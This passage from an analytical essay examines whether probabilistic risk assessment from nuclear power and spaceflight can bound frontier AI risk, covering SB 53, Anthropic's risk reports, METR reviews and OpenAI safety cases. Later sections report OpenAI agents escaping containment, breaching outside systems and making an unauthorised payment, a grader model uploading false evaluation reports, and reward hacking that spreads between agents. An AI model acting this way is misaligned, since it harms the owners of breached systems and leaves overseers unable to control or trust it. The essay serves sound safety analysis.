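The Code also leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable and how large the safety margin should be. The company has to justify its answer in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and state what would make the justification invalid. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine these companies in August 2026, so an official can now dispute the reasoning, but the Code sets no figure to check it against.

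### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. They must also follow the framework and publish a summary of their assessment when they release a new model.

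SB 53 quantifies the severity of a catastrophic risk but not its likelihood. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the law does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as material. It also does not set a maximum level of risk or require the state to approve a release.

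OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May to show how its practices fit both SB 53 and the EU Code. Its capability thresholds are still the foundation. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework uses the same figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could discourage them from publishing numerical estimates. If a company gives a probability of 0.1%, a prosecutor can look for internal estimates of 2%, but it would be much harder to show that a company lied when it called the risk "low".

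### Anthropic's ratings in words

Anthropic has published several reports on the risk of harm from models with misaligned goals. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of a model's actions contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 also rated the risk "very low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating was "low" by August. Without numbers, a reader cannot tell whether the risk had risen by half or tenfold.

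The August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), runs to 186 pages and also covers automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons. Its argument about misalignment has a structure that a PRA analyst would recognise. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, divides misalignment into types, and rates how likely or harmful each type is and how likely its safeguards are to prevent the harm:

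| Type of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in certain contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |

This is like an event tree with words instead of probabilities on its branches, so readers must choose numbers before they can calculate the overall risk. For pervasive misalignment, one reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%, which leaves a 0.4% chance of a catastrophe that the safeguards fail to prevent. Another might take them to mean 10% and 50%, which leaves a 5% chance. Both readings are reasonable, but the second gives a risk more than ten times as high.

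Anthropic gives four reasons for rating pervasive misalignment "very unlikely": its experience with earlier models, its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models, how it trained its current models, and its tests of their behaviour. Based on any one of these reasons alone, it rates pervasive misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Several weak reasons support a strong conclusion best when they are independent, but some of the reasons in Anthropic's report share the assumption that a model could not hide its misalignment from the company. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned before any checks, and each of two checks would miss the misalignment 20% of the time. If neither check finds anything, the chance falls to 0.4% if their errors are independent, but only to 2.2% if a model that fools one check always fools the other. Anthropic argues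 separately that its models are unlikely to be able to hide misalignment this well, and lists the possibility that it is wrong among the report's limitations.

The August report also corrected an earlier rating. According to the commentary, Anthropic raised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The earlier rating had therefore been based on more protection than existed. Mylius's STPA study includes a similar problem, in which a safeguard stops working without anybody realising.

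### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several parts of these reports. In May, METR (2026) published its first review of the section on automated research, finding that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR updated its review to cover them.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of the August report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on how it had trained its models to behave. It also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's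 methods would have detected a higher risk.

An expert can think the most likely figure for a risk is 1% and still be unable to rule out 20%. A developer that releases a model based on the best guess would follow a much looser rule than one that waits until it can rule out the higher figure, though both could describe the risk as "low".

How long the low rating lasts also depends on the reason for it. Safeguards that work this year may still work next year, but if the risk is low because of what the models cannot do, each more capable model needs a new assessment.

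The October review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much more access for its November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that this information could help other developers move faster.

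Anthropic's threshold for automated research is roughly a doubling in the pace of AI progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic and METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, reached different views on whether models had crossed the threshold, even though capability thresholds are supposed to be easier to check than risk thresholds.

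Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of verifying developers' claims, because the claims are too general to prove or disprove and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators' work.

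To satisfy this demand, a company that published a probability would also have to publish the evidence for it. If it published only the evidence, readers would be unsure what it had concluded. As of December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish a probability that its models will cause a catastrophe.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI moved towards safety cases after a series of incidents with AI agents in 2026. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and accepted that they would be hard to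 make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* announced that the company had introduced safety cases. OpenAI now also reviews a model before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before releasing it. The first review fills a gap in many capability thresholds, which apply only when a company wants to release a model, even though a model can do damage while still in the laboratory.

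A safety case can include probabilities but does not have to. Nuclear operators often include a PRA as part of the evidence, using it to analyze combinations of failures and leaving matters such as staff training to the broader argument. An AI developer could likewise calculate probabilities for the steps it can measure, such as how often a monitor misses an attempted escape, and make a qualitative argument about the rest.

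The developer still writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal modelled on the American system for certifying aircraft, would give that decision to a regulator. A company would need permission before a large training run, and would then have to agree with the regulator on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. The main obstacles the proposal identifies include writing a complete list and designing experiments that people can trust. A developer that assesses its own safety case has both problems too.

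### Comparison with nuclear limits

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and safety organisations are replacing established limits on risk with weaker and vaguer ones. The first nuclear risk analyses led to limits that society came to accept for dangerous systems. Khlaaf and Myers West say developers now justify looser standards by citing an arms race and speculative threats to humanity's existence, and so take over a decision that belongs to the public. Khlaaf and Myers West are most concerned about military uses.

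Capability thresholds do not correspond to any stated level of risk, so it is hard to check directly whether AI limits are laxer than those for other hazards. Righetti's model of bioterrorism allows a rough comparison. In its main scenario, without new safeguards, an AI system adds 0.85 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that could kill millions. Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, under which a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of killing 1,000 people is unacceptable. The AI system's added risk is 85 times that probability, for a far deadlier event. Righetti's estimate is very uncertain, but it would have to be much too high for the system to meet the British limit.

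Developers' best reply is that a risk limit should depend on the benefits. American nuclear regulators took this view when they compared the risks of nuclear power with those of coal. If an AI system added 8,000 expected deaths a year but led to medical discoveries that saved 100,000 lives, a limit copied from chemical transport would do more harm than good. This is a good argument for giving AI its own limit, but a developer that makes it needs an estimate of the risk to weigh against the benefits, and the leading developers do not publish one. The argument also does not apply to a model inside a reactor's control system or a weapon, where limits already exist.

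Developers can argue that their model adds little risk if a competitor is about to release a similar one. Koessler and colleagues generally favour counting only the risk that AI adds, but warn that each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Ten companies together might raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, even though each adds almost nothing to the risk from the other nine. A regulator could prevent this by comparing the risk with each model to the risk in a world without frontier AI, though it would then also have to estimate the risk in that world.

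## Whether assessments find the hazards that matter

A limit on risk protects people only if the estimate behind it includes the hazards that turn out to matter. Assessors can leave a hazard out, underrate it, or list all the parts of an accident without seeing how they connect. Critics expect PRA to fail in all these ways when applied to AI, while supporters think the alternatives miss more. Analysts have used PRA on reactors for half a century, long enough to compare some of their predictions with what happened.

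### The 1975 estimates and the Lewis committee

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, took three years and cost about $4 million. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and predicted that most melts would do little harm outside the plant. For 100 reactors together, it put the yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million, about the same as the chance of a meteorite doing so. The study gave its probabilities an error factor of five in either direction, which means a range of 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000 for core melts.

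Operating experience could confirm very little of this. American plants of the type in the study had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a core melt. By the 3/T rule described earlier, that record ruled out only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year.

The team accepted that it could not prove it had considered every accident, but thought it unlikely that it had missed one large enough to change the overall risk. This confidence was reasonable because a large release of radioactivity can happen only if the fuel melts, so the analysts could start from melted fuel and work backwards through everything that might cause it. Harm from a general-purpose AI system does not depend on any single event like this.

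In 1977 the NRC asked a committee that included both critics and defenders of the study to review it. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the committee. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core melt estimate was too high or too low. But they were sure that the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error, and they blamed thin data, poor statistics and a weak treatment of common-cause failures. They also doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk.

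Some of the study's other errors overstated the risk. It did not account for operators' ability to improvise, although operators at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had improvised successfully during a 1975 fire that damaged more than 1,600 cables.

Lewis and colleagues thought that no event tree or fault tree could be complete in the mathematical sense. They judged an analysis by whether analysts could show with reasonable assurance that they had left out only small contributions to risk. They still called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. Where data were lacking, they advised analysts to map how accidents could develop without feeling pressure to put numbers on them. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established.

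Lewis replied "That's exactly right" when an interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* asked whether the findings might be right but impossible to check. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the nuclear industry's research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), was less critical. It argued that the study could have understated the risk by a factor of four at most, and had probably overstated it. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's executive summary.

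### What the study foresaw of Three Mile Island

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps that normally supplied its cooling system failed, and maintenance work had left the backup pumps unable to deliver water. A relief valve opened as designed to release pressure, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. On the control panel, the valve appeared to have closed. The operators misread the situation and shut down pumps that the core needed.

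The study had ranked minor events such as small leaks and human error above catastrophic failures, and Three Mile Island involved both a small leak and human error. The study also correctly predicted that the containment would hold most of the radioactive material after a melt like this one. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect the finding about small leaks.

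The study did not include the sequence of events that occurred. According to the NRC's 2016 history of the study, the analysts had not identified a case in which operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps they needed. They had also modelled a reactor from a different manufacturer. According to an article from Resources, they also seem not to have considered the hydrogen bubble that formed inside the reactor, one of the most worrying parts of the accident.

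The study therefore identified most parts of the accident but missed a link between them. Knowing that small leaks were dangerous was enough for a regulator deciding what to research, but the operators needed to know that a particular indicator could mislead them, which is the kind of flaw Leveson's method is designed to find.

The Three Mile Island accident restored the reputation of PRA. The NRC's account of the period describes the method as dead for two months, until several official inquiries into the accident called for more of it.

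### Predicted and observed core melts

American commercial reactors had run for perhaps 400 reactor-years when the accident happened. At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt by then was about 2%. At the top of its stated range, 1 in 4,000, the chance was about 10%. The accident was a reason to suspect that the estimate was too low, but it could also have been bad luck.

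Analysts now have much more operating experience to draw on, but the result depends on what they count. The world's power reactors had run for about 20,000 reactor-years by 2025, and American reactors accounted for about a quarter of that. The figures below are rounded.

| What the analyst counts | Core melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Melts expected at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American commercial reactors | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.25 |
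| Accidents worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 |
| Reactors worldwide, with three at Fukushima | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 |
| The same, plus partial melts at Fermi 1 (1966) and Saint-Laurent (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 |

The American record is compatible with the estimate, which implies a 22% chance of at least one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years. The worldwide rate per reactor is five times the estimate, at the upper limit of the study's range. Only the last row of the table falls outside that range.

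Defenders of the study can object to most of these counts. It covered American water-cooled plants, whereas Chernobyl had a very different design and Saint-Laurent was gas-cooled. Siu and colleagues object to pooling plants in this way at all. But every serious accident is unusual in some way, and an analyst who excludes each one for that reason will always find that the prediction was right.

Near misses provide more data. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a 1982 NRC review screened 19,400 reports from American plants for 1969 to 1979 and assessed the core-damage risk from 52 significant events. Three Mile Island counted as 100%. If each of the other 51 events had a 1% chance of ending in a melt, together they would add about half a melt to the total. However, analysts estimate these chances with the same kinds of trees, so a link missing from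 the trees would also distort the count of near misses.

*WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, compares the study's predictions with operating experience. It cites EPRI's view that the margins of error were perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily by much. The longer record broadly supports that view. Robert Budnitz, who served on Lewis's committee, later told the NRC that the study's frequencies were "more or less right" and that it had captured every important accident sequence. His assessment is generous, given that the committee had doubted the study's treatment of earthquakes.

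### Fukushima and common-cause failure

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the power grid. Its emergency generators started and supplied power to cool the reactors that had been running. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site and left only one generator working, and three reactors melted down.

If each of 12 generators failed to start 1 time in 100, and the failures were independent, all 12 would fail together once in 10²⁴ attempts. But one wave could flood most of the generators and their electrical equipment, so the chance of losing them depended almost entirely on how often such a wave would come. Geologists had found evidence that a very large tsunami hit that coast in 869.

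Analysts often model this with a single number, β, for the share of failures that have a common cause. If two safeguards each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the probability that the common cause disables both safeguards, and the second is the probability that separate failures coincide. With p at 1 in 100 and β at 10%, P is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 1 in 900, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the failures are independent. The table also shows the result when the common cause can disable a third safeguard.

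| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

Adding a third safeguard makes total failure 100 times less likely if the safeguards fail independently, but only 7% less likely if a tenth of failures have a common cause. In the second case, the developer would do better to find the common cause or to replace one safeguard with one that works differently.

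The assessor's estimate of β therefore matters more than a precise failure rate for each part. Reactor analysts can estimate β from decades of equipment records, but an AI developer that uses one model to monitor another has much less data. Kolt and colleagues note that a weakness to one type of attack can extend to different models with similar architectures, so buying the monitor from another company may not make it independent.

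Analysts had already considered the kind of accident that happened at Fukushima. The Reactor Safety Study identified station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power, as an important danger in 1975, and the NRC examined accidents caused by earthquakes and floods in a 1990 study of five American plants. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the site, far above the height the plant was designed for. TEPCO did not strengthen the plant's defences in time because the people in charge treated the hazard as too unlikely to act on.

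### Two estimates for the space shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle *Challenger*. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one.

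*Challenger* broke up on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The managers' estimate implied a 1 in 4,000 chance of losing a shuttle by then, while the engineers' implied 22%. NASA lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The managers had also misread a warning. On earlier flights, hot gas had burned up to a third of the way through one of the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The managers called this a safety factor of three because two-thirds of the seal remained, although the designers had not expected the seals to burn at all. Each joint had a second seal as a backup, but the cold on the morning of the launch stiffened both.

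Neither estimate came from a full PRA, so the managers' error does not count against the method. NASA analysts later carried out a full PRA and applied it to past flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), by Teri Hamlin and colleagues, puts the risk at roughly 1 in 10 on the early flights and about 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. If that is right, even the engineers were too optimistic by a factor of ten. At 1 in 10, there was a 27% chance of losing no more than one shuttle in the first 25 flights, so NASA could have been moderately lucky. But the analysts knew about dangers that only later flights had revealed, including the one that destroyed *Columbia* in 2003, so an assessment in 1981 would probably have given a lower risk.

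### Warnings, repairs and hindsight

PRA has often pointed to a weakness years before anyone dealt with it. The NRC did not issue a rule on station blackout until 1988, 13 years after the Reactor Safety Study had drawn attention to it. In *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (1994), Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck found that 15% of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile failure. Their model included insulation that broke off the fuel tank and hit the tiles. *Columbia* was lost after a piece of this insulation hit the front edge of its wing, which had panels of a different material that the model did not cover.

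Critics can find an omission like this after any accident because they know what to look for, but few of them predicted the sequence at Three Mile Island either. The clearest warning came from an incident eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same kind of valve stuck open and the operators also cut the flow of water. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged, and the lesson did not reach the operators in Pennsylvania.

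Successful predictions are also harder to see. During work on the Reactor Safety Study, analysts found that a problem with a type of valve was the largest contributor to the likelihood of a core melt in one kind of reactor. By 1978 the problem had been dealt with in the affected reactors, but nobody can know whether this prevented a melt.

Hindsight can also make PRA look better than it was, because a study with thousands of accident sequences will usually contain one that resembles the next accident. Its defenders can then say they foresaw it. A fairer measure is how high the assessors ranked the hazard beforehand. By that measure, the Reactor Safety Study did well on small leaks and badly on fires and earthquakes.

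### OpenAI's agent incidents

Frontier AI is too new to have a record like the one for reactors, but a series of incidents in 2026 allows a first test. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) describes cases, reported in July, in which OpenAI's agents escaped the environments meant to contain them and breached systems at companies including Hugging Face and Modal. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, *Fortune*, 2026) describes the first six incidents that OpenAI published under a new disclosure framework in September.

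The total number of incidents had reached 19 by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an agent got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI rated two of the four newest cases "critical".

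An OpenAI agent also breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not hear of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI did not name the website in the hospital bed case, so it is unclear whether the two cases are the same incident.

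OpenAI had already named the general hazard, loss of control, in its *Frontier Governance Framework* from May. It is one of three kinds of risk whose severity and probability the company estimates, along with cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction.

OpenAI does not publish its estimates, so it is harder to tell whether it underrated the hazard, but its response suggests that it did. After the incidents, it blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all traffic from evaluations and reinforcement learning. Both measures were available earlier, and a company that expected its agents to break into outside systems would probably have taken them. But this judgement also relies on hindsight, since OpenAI had many possible precautions to choose from.

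The best explanation is probably that developers did not see training and testing as possible sources of danger. They test a model to find out whether it is safe to release, so they tend to think of testing as a safeguard. In these cases, training and testing created the danger by giving a persistent agent a difficult task and a way to reach other people's computers. Thresholds that apply only at release, a gap mentioned earlier, would not catch this.

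The automated graders that score a model's work may have been another link. In the hospital bed case, the grader marked some of the agent's answers correct despite how the agent had obtained the data. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that a scoring program that fails to detect cheating rewards it and makes it more likely next time. In the most recent case, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload false reports about an evaluation. An assessor who treated the grader as an independent check on the agent would have underestimated the chance that both would go wrong.

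Some incidents also fell outside the categories regulators had chosen. Outside researchers found that agents had filled an obscure German wiki with messages. Fortune (2026) reported that the same group then found more websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had posted messages and shared data with one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki incident was not clearly either.

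An assessor using PRA for AI might have found the missed link by considering the agent's persistence and tool access together, but this is only a guess, because there are no published assessments to check. Nobody can yet compare predicted and observed incident rates for AI either, because the counts depend heavily on who reports. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference may only mean that Anthropic had written down more of its incidents.

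### Cheating that spreads between agents

Developers usually test one model at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which its instructions prohibited.

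These results, from several experiments, are for one OpenAI model:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat themselves. An assessor who recorded only the usual measure, how often the reviewer caught a cheat, would rate the reviewer an excellent safeguard and miss the later cheating.

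Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This last comparison is weaker evidence than the table, because after the first round Vaid did not control which agents had a cheating neighbour. If some problems were easier to cheat on, more agents and more of their neighbours would have cheated for that reason alone.

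Suppose a developer has three agents solve a problem one after another and counts on at least one of them to be honest. Using the 7% figure from tests of single agents, an assessor would calculate the chance that all three cheat as 0.07³, or about 1 in 2,900. If each agent sees the previous agent's accepted work and responds as Vaid's agents did, the chance is 0.07 × 0.94 × 0.94, or about 1 in 16. The assessor's estimate for the team is too low by a factor of about 180, even though the figure for a single agent is correct.

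Vaid concludes that evaluations should let agents see the graded work of other agents. The experiments support this, though they do not show that every team of agents is dangerous. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. When agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, so how models compare may depend on the task.

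Now that somebody has measured this hazard, an assessor can add it to a PRA by replacing the 7% with a conditional probability. But nobody would have found the 94% by examining a single agent more carefully.

### Harm that builds up slowly

Everything so far in this section has involved an event with a specific date. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that a catastrophe need not begin with one. Kasirzadeh calls a catastrophe decisive if a very powerful system causes it abruptly. In the accumulative type, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure software, surveillance, lost jobs and declining trust, gradually weaken a society's institutions. A shock that the society would once have survived then causes a collapse it cannot reverse.

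A simple calculation shows why an assessor might miss this. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a major shock, such as a long power cut across several regions, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a healthy society would collapse as a result. The yearly risk of collapse is then 1 in 10,000. If AI weakens institutions so that the chance of a shock causing collapse grows by 30% a year, next year's risk will be only 1.3 in 10,000, and an assessor looking one year ahead will see little reason for concern. After 20 years, a shock will have a 19% chance of causing collapse, and the yearly risk will be about 1 in 53.

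The event tree for the final year would start with the power cut, and an investigator might blame the power company. But most of the increase in risk would have come from changes that nobody recorded as incidents. California's SB 53 would not count those changes as a catastrophic risk, because its definition requires a single incident. Each developer could truthfully say that its own products had contributed very little.

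PRA can represent a probability that changes over time, and PRA for AI has propagation operators for harm that accumulates. But while engineers can inspect an ageing pipe and calculate how long it will last, there is no agreed way to measure how close a society's institutions are to failing, or how much of the damage is due to AI. An assessor would have to guess the 30% growth rate. At 10%, the yearly risk after 20 years would be about 1 in 1,500, and if institutions adapted as fast as AI weakened them, the risk would not rise.

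Kasirzadeh's argument is also hard to test, because almost any bad trend could be a sign of accumulating risk, and societies have often recovered from such trends. But a regulator could still act on it. Instead of assessing each new model only against the one before it, the regulator could choose a fixed baseline year and track a few measures against it, such as how many hospitals could still operate if their AI systems failed.

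## Whether experts can estimate unprecedented risks

An assessor who has found every important hazard still has to estimate how likely each one is. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so assessors usually ask people for their estimates. Critics believe these estimates are guesses that look like measurements when written as percentages. Biology is a good place to test this criticism, because researchers have asked the same people to forecast both a biological catastrophe and the result of a laboratory experiment.

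### A survey on human-caused epidemics

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. That estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The generalists gave similar answers.

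The experts' median estimate was 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make a living influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and the law required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

These medians hide a lot of disagreement. The error bars in the survey's summary show the uncertainty in the median, not the spread of the answers. In a later survey, the Institute asked 77 people a similar question. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of them answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Those two answers differ by a factor of 200 and are three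 likelihood levels apart in PRA for AI.

Most of the experts in the first survey did not expect AI to reach the virology threshold until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, so the condition attached to the 1.5% was met before the study came out. The 77 people in the later survey answered after that, but their median was still 0.3% rather than close to 1.5%. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the groups had different members and the second question also counted epidemics that cause $1 trillion of damage. But they suggest that a forecast conditional on AI gaining a capability may be a poor guide to what people will think once AI has it.

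### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The later survey also asked for predictions about a randomised trial run by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, and described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

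| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Superforecasters came closest to the result, followed by the 30 biosecurity experts and then the virologists, who know the work best. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

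The ranking also depends on which quantity is scored. A risk model needs an estimate of how much AI helps. The virologists' medians imply that AI makes success about 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' imply that it doubles the chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated a multiplier of 1.3 for the core tasks, with a 95% range of 0.7 to 2.4. Comparing medians is rough, but the virologists may have done better on this measure, which is the one that matters for risk.

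The trial does not rule out that AI helps beginners. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with language models got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The gain was much larger in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where novices' accuracy on biology problems solved at a computer rose from about 5% to over 17%. Estimates of laboratory uplift based on such tests would probably have been too high. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case.

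Three months after the first round, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates of the risk of an epidemic, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which AI raised success from 5% to 25%, their median estimate was 0.7%. The second-round answers were closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers by then, so this is weak evidence that they had moved closer to the truth.

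A good forecast of the trial shows that someone can judge how hard laboratory work is for a beginner. The chance of an epidemic also depends on how many people want to cause one, whether anyone stops them and how well the disease spreads, and the trial tested none of these. The Forecasting Research Institute's larger 2022 tournament gives another reason for doubt. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast both near-term events and threats to humanity. By 2025 the Institute could score 38 of the questions, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these and their views on long-term risk.

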